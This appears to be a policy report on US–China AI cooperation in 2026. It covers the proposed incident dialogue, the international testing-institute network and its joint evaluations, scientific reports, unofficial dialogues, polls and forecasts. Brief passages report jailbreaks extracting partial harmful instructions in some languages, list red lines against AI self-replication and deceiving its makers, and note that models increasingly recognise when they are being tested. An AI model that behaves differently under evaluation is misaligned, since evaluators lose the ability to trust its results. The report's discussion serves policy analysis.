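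The most popular explanation for the talks is the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The timing fits, because Anthropic announced the model in April and the presidents agreed to talk in May. A warning channel for serious incidents also suits a danger that neither country can contain alone. Officials' words support this explanation only loosely. Bessent spoke of "shared risks" and of serious incidents involving either side's models, and the September texts refer to risks without naming any. Diplomats would have reasons to stay vague, though. China had been refused access to Mythos, and Washington would not have wanted to suggest that an American product had forced it to negotiate.

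The trade truce is the best-documented explanation, at least for when and how the governments talked. Trade negotiators held the September discussion within the trade mechanism, and China's commerce ministry announced it. The leaders extended the truce at the same summit. Without the truce, it is hard to imagine Xi paying a state visit or Bessent and He meeting to prepare for one. But the truce was almost eleven months old by then and had produced no AI talks for most of that time, so although it made the talks possible, something else put AI on the agenda.

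American confidence in its lead is a weaker explanation. In the New York speech, Bessent spoke of reconciling "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", which at least implies that a leading country has duties as well as advantages. Trump, however, treated the American lead as something that guardrails would endanger, and so as a reason to agree to less. Confidence may have made the administration feel safe talking, but there is little sign that it made the administration want an agreement.

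Public alarm could explain why events moved quickly in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* noted that the announcement followed weeks of growing calls from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter rules on AI. A dialogue with China was an easy way to respond because it imposed nothing on American companies. But alarm in September cannot explain the agreement in May. No official has cited public alarm as a reason, though officials seldom admit to acting under pressure.

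These causes probably worked together, with new models giving the two governments a subject, the truce giving them a place to discuss it, and public concern giving Washington a reason to announce something quickly. If so, the talks depend heavily on the truce, which now runs only until January 2027. The danger from new models will probably outlast the truce, so both governments have a reason to move the dialogue outside the trade talks.

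### What leaders' statements are worth

Trump and Xi probably both wanted the talks at the time, since each publicly agreed to them despite some embarrassment. Trump had presented AI as a race against China, so agreeing to discuss its dangers with Xi exposed him to criticism at home. For China, a bilateral channel fit poorly with its insistence on working through the UN.

A statement is much weaker evidence of what either government will do in two years. Leaders can drop a promise to exchange views without breaking a law, notifying a parliament or even announcing it, and the Geneva talks ended this way. Statements also depend on the people who make them. The Associated Press described Trump as remarkably warm towards Xi in September, little more than a year after he escalated a trade war. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor will inherit a friendly phrase about strategic stability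 and perhaps an office with a telephone line.

Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the same weakness and thinks the two governments are trying to correct it. Wang told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management "suggests an effort to make that stability more durable and institutionalized". The effort is still mostly a plan, as the public record shows no working group on AI, no regular schedule and no official below Bessent and He responsible for the subject.

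### The case against small channels, and for them

Sceptics object that the agreements contain nothing to enforce. They do not require either government to test a model, delay a release or report an incident, and their language is so general that each government can claim to have complied whatever it does. Some sceptics also think that talks can do harm. Before the Washington summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, argued that the United States should define stability as "the absence of coercive Chinese behavior", not simply as continued talks between leaders. It argued that a relationship that restrained American responses while Chinese pressure continued would serve Beijing better than Washington.

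Heritage was writing about the whole relationship, including Taiwan, and its argument is weaker for AI. Exchanging warnings does not obviously restrain the United States, and Washington tightened its chip rules the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. The danger would become real if American officials, to keep the dialogue going, began to hold back measures they thought necessary.

The better sceptical argument is that China has repeatedly cut off talks to punish the United States for something else, so a channel on AI could be closed when it is needed most. China suspended several military channels in August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and the two presidents agreed to restore them only in November 2023. During that break, American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, and China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary.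 In July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting on AI, China halted talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

Supporters of the talks can answer that the military channels did reopen, and that governments rarely begin with strong agreements. Berkowitz mentions that some people have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The original was a pair of teleprinters, and the 1963 agreement specified the machines, the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio link. It went into service 71 days after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the agreement. By 5 December 2026, 71 days after the White House announced the AI channel, neither the United States nor China had described any part of it.

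The comparison is a little unfair, since a teleprinter line is easier to specify than an AI incident. A closer model may be the 1972 agreement to stop American and Soviet naval ships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea. It set out signals and safe manoeuvres, though it did not limit weapons, and it brought naval officers from both countries together every year to review what had gone wrong. Those meetings continued through the 1980s, when relations between the governments were at times very poor. Officers on both sides had a practical interest in avoiding collisions, and the meetings gave them a regular time to discuss how.

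These examples suggest that a channel is more likely to last if it has a precise subject, named people and meetings that take place whether or not the leaders are on good terms. They were chosen in hindsight, though, and people tend to remember the channels that grew and forget those that went unused. The AI dialogue has only the outline of a subject, and it lacks named people and a regular meeting. The presidents could settle all of this without a treaty, and could do so soon, because they agreed in September to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida this December.

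Yuyuan Tantian wrote in October that the policy window had opened and that both sides were willing but still had to work out how. The record of 2026 supports the claim about willingness. Officials from the two governments went 28 months without a meeting on AI, but both governments now say they want to talk about it. They have also put severe incidents, which the Paris and New Delhi summit declarations left out, near the centre of the agenda. This is the strongest evidence so far that the window has opened somewhat since 2024, though the agreement is still less substantial than what 28 governments, including these two, signed at Bletchley.

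## Cooperation among scientists and government testing institutes

Between the official US–China talks of 2024 and those of 2026, scientists and government testers kept working across borders. Researchers can write papers and compare test results without a presidential summit, so their work might continue when diplomacy fails. If it does, governments will have expertise and personal contacts when they next want an agreement. But these researchers depend on governments, which decide what public institutes may work on and can block access to the models they test.

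### The network of institutes

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Ten states and the EU agreed at the Seoul summit to link these institutes, and the resulting network first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet from the American standards agency NIST, lists ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy supported the plan in Seoul but did not join.

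The United States became the first chair. Governments and foundations also pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-made images that people might mistake for real ones. About a third of that was to come from USAID, the American aid agency, which the Trump administration closed the next year.

The network dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. When the network met in Seoul in July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) listed the same ten members, including the United States. The network has survived a change of government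 in Washington, but it has not grown and does not include China.

### Three joint tests

The members have tested models together three times.

| Test | Participants | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore, with input from others | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages |
| First half of 2025 | Every member except the US | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Harmful requests in ten languages |
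| Mid-2025 | Every member except the US | Two models as agents and two as judges; two others for hacking | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking exercises |

The first test was a trial of methods. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the three institutes gave the same model the same maths problems, but it scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States'. The teams compared their code and traced the gap to differences in how the software read the model's answers and in the maximum length of those answers. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

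The larger gap on the reading test came from how the teams prompted the model, not from a mistake. The American team gave the model detailed instructions, asked it to reason step by step, and scored it at 82.7 out of 100. The British team gave it basic instructions and scored it at 73.3.

A gap this large would matter a great deal in an agreement on dangerous models. Suppose governments promised to hold back any model that scored above 80 on a test of skill with biological weapons. With a gap like the one in the reading test, American testers would stop a model that British testers would let through, and each could accuse the other of cheating. The shared thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul therefore require common testing methods.

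*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second test, in which institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to see whether safeguards worked outside English. The safeguards mostly worked, with results within about 10–15% of those in English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around them. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning but then provided part of the harmful instructions.

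The third test covered AI agents equipped with software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model passed about 46% of the fraud and data-leak tasks on average and the other about 23%. These figures overstate the danger, because a model could also fail by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to use its tools. In English, about 30% of attempts at harmless tasks broke down in this way. The two AI judges were also unreliable. The better one disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language.

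Britain, the EU and Australia ran the hacking exercises. The choice of exercise affected the success rate more than anything else the testers varied, and doubling the amount of text a model could process made almost no difference. The United States did not take part, but the testers used code that its institute had published.

The exercises were small, with only one run of 156 fraud and data-leak tasks for each model in each language. None of the three reports describes a test of an unreleased model. Seah and colleagues say they cared more about method than the scores.

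The network drew on these lessons in February 2026, when it published eight points of consensus. These include setting a clear objective before testing, reporting enough detail for others to repeat a test, and stating how uncertain the results are. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists questions that members had not settled, such as how much to publish when a test could teach someone to do harm. A longer guide for outside evaluators followed in July. Some members also work in pairs. South Korea and Singapore, for example, tested whether agents leak data during ordinary office tasks, as Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* explains.

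### New names and new remits

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after it refused to sign the Paris statement. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and announced a new team on criminal misuse. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change", and told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities it had always had. The record mostly supports Kyle, since the institute went on to lead the network's hacking exercises and later to coordinate the network.

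The American change went further. In June 2025 the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose job is to write guidelines on AI security and help industry develop voluntary standards. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part in the network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The network's founding mission statement referred to a common understanding of risks and to benefits for countries at every stage of development.

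CAISI has been less active in joint testing than its predecessor, which led the first exercise. But CAISI hosted the network's December 2025 meeting in San Diego, and its draft guidance contributed to the February consensus. Politics may not explain CAISI's absence from the second exercise, because the network was already planning more joint testing before Trump took office.

The American body may have changed its name again. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) named the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" as a partner. The center is probably CAISI, since Trump had just adopted "Super Intelligence" as the official term for AI, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

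### Washington interrupts British testing

The British institute's most valuable work depends on access to models before their public release. In December 2024, the British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before release and gave the company their findings, according to NIST. But the British institute has no legal power to demand access and relies on the goodwill of the companies, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

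In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until American officials had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure first that American systems were secure, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives a shorter reason: "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, so the White House may not have been the only obstacle to testing.

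The administration dropped the request about two weeks later, according to a Telegraph report that The Straits Times cited on 12 October in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their institutes. They promised to share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated tests and staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

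This is the clearest case of politics overriding working-level cooperation. News of the request appeared on 25 September, the same day the White House announced its AI dialogue with China. The administration was willing to exchange views with a rival while holding back models from one of its closest allies, probably because sharing views gives away much less. The quick reversal suggests that it wanted to test first and did not object to British testing itself. But nothing prevents it from making the same request before the next important release.

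### China's counterpart

China has had a counterpart to these institutes since February 2025, when several Chinese research bodies launched the China AI Development and Safety Research Network. They include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) by Yaqi Li, a recent international relations graduate and a runner-up in the China Focus blog's annual essay contest. Two of the network's members have direct government ties. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment call the network a "loose coalition" rather than an independent institute.

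MacCarthy and Schonander regret that the international network does not include China, and think US–China talks could develop into a similar network. China's looser structure makes this harder, because foreign testers would need to know which Chinese organisation could share results and answer for their accuracy. The US government's stated aim of countering authoritarian influence is a bigger obstacle. Because China is not in the network, the joint tests provide no evidence about whether American and Chinese testers could work together.

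### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report includes Chinese experts. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Unlike the UN Scientific Panel, it depends on voluntary government support.

Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated experts to advise on the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD. More than 30 countries and international organisations still backed the report in November 2025, according to a press release on a shorter update (International AI Safety Report, 2025). The second full edition, published in February 2026, had a similar number of backers, including China and Britain, but the United States declined to back it, as Bengio confirmed to Time magazine.

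Most of the science is the same in the two editions. Both sort the dangers into misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society. In 2025 the experts agreed that AI was already causing some harms, such as scams and fake sexual images, and that no technique could reliably prevent the more serious ones. They disagreed about how fast AI would improve and how likely people were to lose control of it.

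By 2026 the evidence on some serious risks was stronger. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Models had also become more likely to recognise when someone was testing them, which makes a good test result less reassuring. The experts still disagreed about the risk of losing control of AI.

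The American withdrawal is evidence of narrowing cooperation among governments, but not among scientists. American researchers still contributed, and the report did not become vaguer without the US government's support. But the report is meant to give negotiators a common set of facts, and American negotiators can now say that the United States never endorsed it.

### Unofficial dialogues

Scientists and former officials also meet in unofficial dialogues. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, bring together leading researchers from China and the West.

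They reached their best-known agreement in Beijing in March 2024. The signatories, who included Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, set out five "red lines": no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its ability to do these things. Later sessions took place in Venice, Shanghai and London. The Shanghai session, in July 2025, dealt with deception by AI systems.

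The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a separate dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Private foundations pay for it, and China Focus credits this independence with keeping the dialogue going through a pandemic and a trade war. Its most concrete product is a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The two institutions published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026.

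Government decisions are hard to trace to either dialogue. The Lima agreement on human control over nuclear weapons falls within the subject of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, but neither government credited the dialogue in its readout. At the Venice session in September 2024, the scientists asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies, and two years later Washington and Beijing promised a channel for AI incidents, but officials could equally have taken that idea from Cold War hotlines. Li says no mechanism exists for moving the glossary's definitions into American standards. The two governments used different names for the technology when they announced their own dialogue in September 2026.

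These dialogues may also have influence through their participants, who often advise their own governments. Such advice leaves few public traces. Li's clearest example is Jade Leung, who worked at an Oxford research centre on AI governance and later became chief technology officer of the British institute. Her career shows a link between researchers and the British government, but not one between Washington and Beijing.

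### Did research cooperation grow?

Li argues that research cooperation between the United States and China "did not collapse; it intensified" as policy cooperation broke down in Trump's second term. Li gives three reasons: both countries face the same technical risks, no established international body assesses those risks, and researchers who have worked together stay in touch. The second reason was already weak when Li wrote, because the International AI Safety Report existed and the General Assembly had just appointed the UN Scientific Panel.

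Most of the evidence in the essay shows that cooperation continued, not that it grew. Li counts five sessions of the International Dialogues, three of which took place in the fifteen months before Trump returned to office and only two between then and the essay's publication. Li also counts twelve rounds of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, but the sources for that number date from 2024, so they cannot show what happened afterwards. The best evidence of growth is the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that 88 people from 11 countries, including Chinese researchers, signed in mid-2025.

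Counts of joint papers would be a better test, but the essay doesn't include any. Stanford University's AI Index of 2023 found that the number of papers with authors at both American and Chinese institutions had roughly quadrupled since 2010, to around 10,000 a year. The number grew by only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, the slowest rate in that period. This slowdown came before ChatGPT and the chip controls of 2022, so neither can have caused it.

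For recent years, the magazine Wired counted papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences.

| Year | Papers with authors in both countries | All papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 134 | 4,497 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 141 | 5,290 | 2.7% |

The number of joint papers rose by about 5%, but the conference grew by 18%, so their share fell slightly. Joint research was stable in Trump's first year back in office.

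These counts have several weaknesses. They go by where authors work, so a Chinese scientist at an American university counts as American. A paper may list both countries only because a student moved from one to the other while writing it. One conference is a small sample, and its papers reflect work that began many months earlier. Neither count separates AI safety from the rest of the field, so joint papers on image recognition could hold steady while joint work on dangerous models disappeared. There appears to be no annual series that tracks safety research separately.

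Li was right that the researchers' contacts would last, but too pessimistic about governments. Li thought there might be no bilateral framework for AI under Trump, yet within months of the essay the two presidents had agreed to one.

### Work that binds nobody

Governments may tolerate this work because it requires nothing of them, which would make it less reassuring. The network's guidance is voluntary, the dialogues' red lines bind no one, and the joint tests mostly used models that anyone could download. By contrast, when British testing involved early access to new American models, which the White House considered valuable, one request was enough to put that access in doubt.

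The objection is largely right about why the work survives, but that doesn't make the work useless. The institutes learned why their scores differed because three teams met every week and read each other's code, and any future agreement on testing would need people who had already done this. MacCarthy and Schonander even see an advantage in having no commitments. They adopt a suggestion from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment that the United States and China take "parallel" steps, with each introducing a safeguard for its own reasons and telling the other about it. These safeguards can stay in place after the talks end because they don't depend on a bargain.

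Parallel steps are also limited, because each government has to trust what the other tells it. To check a claim about a model's safety, one country's testers would need access to the other's model. The September request shows how difficult that would be, since the US government hesitated to give such access even to Britain.

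## Counts, opinion polls and forecasts

Most evidence about government cooperation on AI consists of events selected by individual writers, and another writer could choose different events and find a different trend. Yearly counts of agreements, repeated surveys and dated forecasts are harder to slant. Researchers have published all three, but none of them directly shows whether governments cooperate on AI more or less than they did in 2023.

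### Databases of AI policy

No published dataset appears to count international AI agreements by year. The closest thing is the OECD's *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)*, a database it has kept since 2019. National officials and OECD analysts submit the entries, each of which lists the initiative's start year and whether it is binding. In principle, anyone could count the intergovernmental entries.

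The result would be hard to trust. The database lists itself as an intergovernmental initiative, so a simple count would give a website the same weight as the Council of Europe's treaty. Entries are also added late. OECD's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the entry for the UN Global Dialogue, dates the launch to September 2025, but an official added it only on 13 May 2026. A count made today would probably miss some of this year's agreements and show a fall caused only by late entries.

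Other databases cover national policy. Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) describes 734 AI initiatives from 78 countries and regional organisations as of 2024. Its total combines national and regional initiatives, so it measures how much policy governments produce but not how much they cooperate on it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 101 laws, policies and similar instruments, and records details such as whom developers must tell about a serious incident and how quickly. Repeating the exercise could show whether national rules are becoming more alike without any agreement between governments. The dataset leaves out the United States and China because it covers only middle powers.

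The ITU claims there is "growing momentum" in cooperation between regions. It supports this with examples, such as a plan by Southeast Asian states, Gulf states and China for a joint framework on data security. It also lists multilateral initiatives up to June 2025, but describes the list as "indicative and non-exhaustive", so it can't be used as a count.

Even a complete, up-to-date count would treat very different texts alike. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sorts the main international instruments by legal force and finds that only one is binding. For 2026, a count would add one point each for the WAICO agreement, the New Delhi Declaration and the Carolina Principles. It would probably subtract nothing for promises that governments dropped, such as the Seoul risk thresholds, so the running total could only rise.

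Comparing the language of the texts would avoid some of these problems. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) analyses the 13 AI policies, guidelines and regulations that met its criteria, all published by supranational bodies between January 2018 and August 2025. Eight came from EU bodies and the rest from the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe. The sample includes no summit declarations and nothing from a China-led body, and with fewer than two documents a year it is too small to show a trend. No published study appears to apply fixed coding rules to all the summit texts, so the simple word counts from Bletchley to New Delhi remain the best comparison available.

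### What the public wants

The largest survey to ask about international AI rules is a joint project of the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, which helped to pay for it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, questioned more than 48,000 people online in 47 countries, including the United States and China, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Respondents said how far they agreed that "AI systems should be regulated by" each of five bodies or methods. The full report, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), gives these results:

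| Who should regulate AI | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| International law and regulation | 76% | 15% | 9% |
| Industry, government and regulators together | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| The government or existing regulators | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| The industry that uses or develops AI | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| A dedicated, independent AI regulator | 64% | 21% | 15% |

Support for international law ranged from 60% to 86% across the countries, so it was at least 60% in both the United States and China. This is good evidence that few people object to the idea, but only weak evidence of how much they want it. Majorities approved of all five options, including regulation by the industry and regulation by an independent body, and respondents did not have to choose between them. Each respondent was also thinking of a particular use of AI, not of frontier models or loss of control. 83% did not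 know of any law or policy on AI in their own country, so many had probably never thought about what they were approving.

The study has limited data on change over time. In 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, the share of respondents who thought AI needed regulation was 71% in both surveys. That question covers regulation in general, and the report gives no such comparison for international law.

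In China, 69% of people think current AI safeguards are sufficient, according to a University of Melbourne and KPMG summary of the Chinese survey results, compared with a third or less in the United States. On these figures, Beijing faces less public pressure for new rules than Washington does, though Chinese respondents may be less willing to criticise their government in a survey.

American polls from autumn 2026 are more informative because some of their questions include a trade-off. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll from two weeks earlier in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy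 humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down if the country might fall behind.

The contrast between the two polls suggests that Americans mind slower AI much less than losing to China, but this is tentative because the polls used different samples and wording. An international agreement could let both countries slow down together, so that neither fell behind. The obvious question is whether people would accept slower development if the other country did too, but no repeated survey appears to have included it in both countries.

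*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from October in which about eight in ten US adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Seth and Quaggin report that 36% of Americans in a Pew Research Center (2026) survey, run from 22 to 28 June, thought China was more advanced than the United States in AI. That makes it harder to persuade the public that the United States can safely negotiate because it leads.

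There is less evidence from China. China Focus' *Threat and Opportunity* reports on a repeated survey of the Chinese public, most recently conducted between October 2025 and January 2026 with 2,506 respondents. In that wave, 73% saw the United States as a threat to China's security. But respondents also placed technological innovation, trade and global security among the areas where the two countries have the most interests in common. This suggests some public openness to talks on AI, though respondents could equally have taken "technological innovation" to mean access to chips.

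Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* reports a survey of students at top Chinese universities about "pausing the development of large-scale AI systems for at least six months worldwide", as proposed in an open letter of March 2023. About 35% were in favour and 43% against. When YouGov had put the question to Americans, around 60% were in favour. The students are not typical of the Chinese public, though, and many of them may hope to work in AI.

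*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey study from July 2026, asks whether a respondent's country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. The question does not mention AI, but future polls could borrow its wording because it makes people weigh cooperation against a possible loss.

### What experts expect by 2035

Between 30 April and 16 June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked foreign policy experts about international AI rules. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* describes the method and results. Respondents placed a slider between a 2035 in which "all major countries adhere to common rules with enforcement mechanisms" and one in which each major country has its own competing framework.

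The median score for coherence was 29 out of 100 and the mean was 32. More than 80% of respondents chose a score below 50. Most of these experts therefore expect fragmentation, but a score of 29 is hard to interpret because only the two ends of the scale have a description. For example, an expert could reasonably answer 29 while expecting the United States and China to test models for biological weapons risks and let each other check the results, with every country keeping its own rules on everything else. Such an agreement would be a major success for cooperation on severe risks. Brandt and Segal report no comparable score for today, so the survey cannot show whether experts expect cooperation to decline.

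More than 70% of the experts thought a binding treaty or a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and 53% thought a US–China conflict would fragment it. When asked what would be most likely to lead to a binding multilateral agreement, they most often chose a deal between the United States and China. This supports the view that an agreement between a few countries could come first and lead to a wider one.

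The sample was narrow. The council recruited respondents from its own members and a network of foreign policy institutes, and received 362 responses, 237 of them complete. Of those who gave their location, 84% were in North America and 3% (about seven people) were in East Asia and the Pacific. Some respondents answered before Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold talks on AI, and all answered before the September announcement. The survey therefore mainly shows what American foreign policy specialists thought in the spring.

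### Forecasts of an agreement

A small change in how a forecasting question defines an event can change the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts in repeated rounds. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The US order against Anthropic's models, which came two days after that round closed, did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

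That question concerns domestic action. For a US–China agreement, the longest public record comes from Metaculus, a website where volunteers make predictions and the site combines them. One of its questions, open since March 2024, is Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024). The treaty has to control or monitor AI development. A nearly identical question, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, asks whether both countries will sign one. Saved copies of the pages give these forecasts:

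| Question | Date | Before 2030 | Before 2035 | Before 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are party to a treaty | October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Both are party to a treaty | July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Both are party to a treaty | August 2025 | 16% | 25% | Not shown |
| Both have signed a treaty | December 2024 | 35% | 58% | 70% |
| Both have signed a treaty | January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% |

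The forecasts for signing are nearly twice as high as those for becoming a party. Signing should be somewhat more likely, since not every signatory ratifies, but part of the gap may exist only because different people answered the two questions. The question about signing had just 19 forecasters in January 2025, and the one about becoming a party seems to have had about as many.

With so few forecasters, small changes in the forecast mean little. Between October 2024 and July 2025, Trump won the election, he returned to office, and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, yet the forecast for 2030 fell by only one point. By August it had fallen three more points, in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*. In late July, the White House had published its AI Action Plan and China had proposed WAICO. Either might explain the drop, but so might one or two forecasters changing their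 minds.

The forecasts are more useful for testing the claim that a missed chance will not come back. If forecasters believed this, they would put most of the probability in the early years and very little afterwards. The chance of a treaty between 2030 and 2035, if there is none before 2030, is:

(chance before 2035 − chance before 2030) ÷ (1 − chance before 2030)

With the July 2025 figures, this is (0.30 − 0.19) ÷ (1 − 0.19), or about 14%. The same calculation gives about 14% for the following five years. Forecasters therefore saw a 19% chance in the four and a half years to 2030, and a somewhat lower but steady chance after that. On the signing question, the chance is 35% before 2030, 35% in the next period and 29% in the one after.

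These forecasters did not expect the opportunity to disappear in 2030. The lower figure after 2030 on the first question is also not strong evidence that agreement gets harder with time, because a failure to agree by 2030 would suggest that agreement between the two countries was difficult all along. The forecasts also do not measure the quality of an agreement, and a treaty signed in 2038 might come too late to prevent the worst harms.

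In June 2026, forecasters on a newer Metaculus question gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. The two countries' presidents had agreed to hold talks a month earlier. There is no earlier reading to compare this with, and no public forecast of a US–China agreement appears to have a reading from after September 2026, so forecasts cannot yet show whether the Super Intelligence Dialogue made a treaty look more likely.

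Forecasters might disagree about whether the September announcement was an agreement. It would not count as a treaty on Metaculus. Mantic, a site that copies questions from a prediction market, has a looser definition of a US–China commitment on AI. Near-identical statements from the two governments count if they appear within 24 hours of each other, which the September texts may have done. But the definition also requires an endorsement from senior officials, and the ones it names do not include the American Treasury secretary or China's vice premier, who prepared the September deal.
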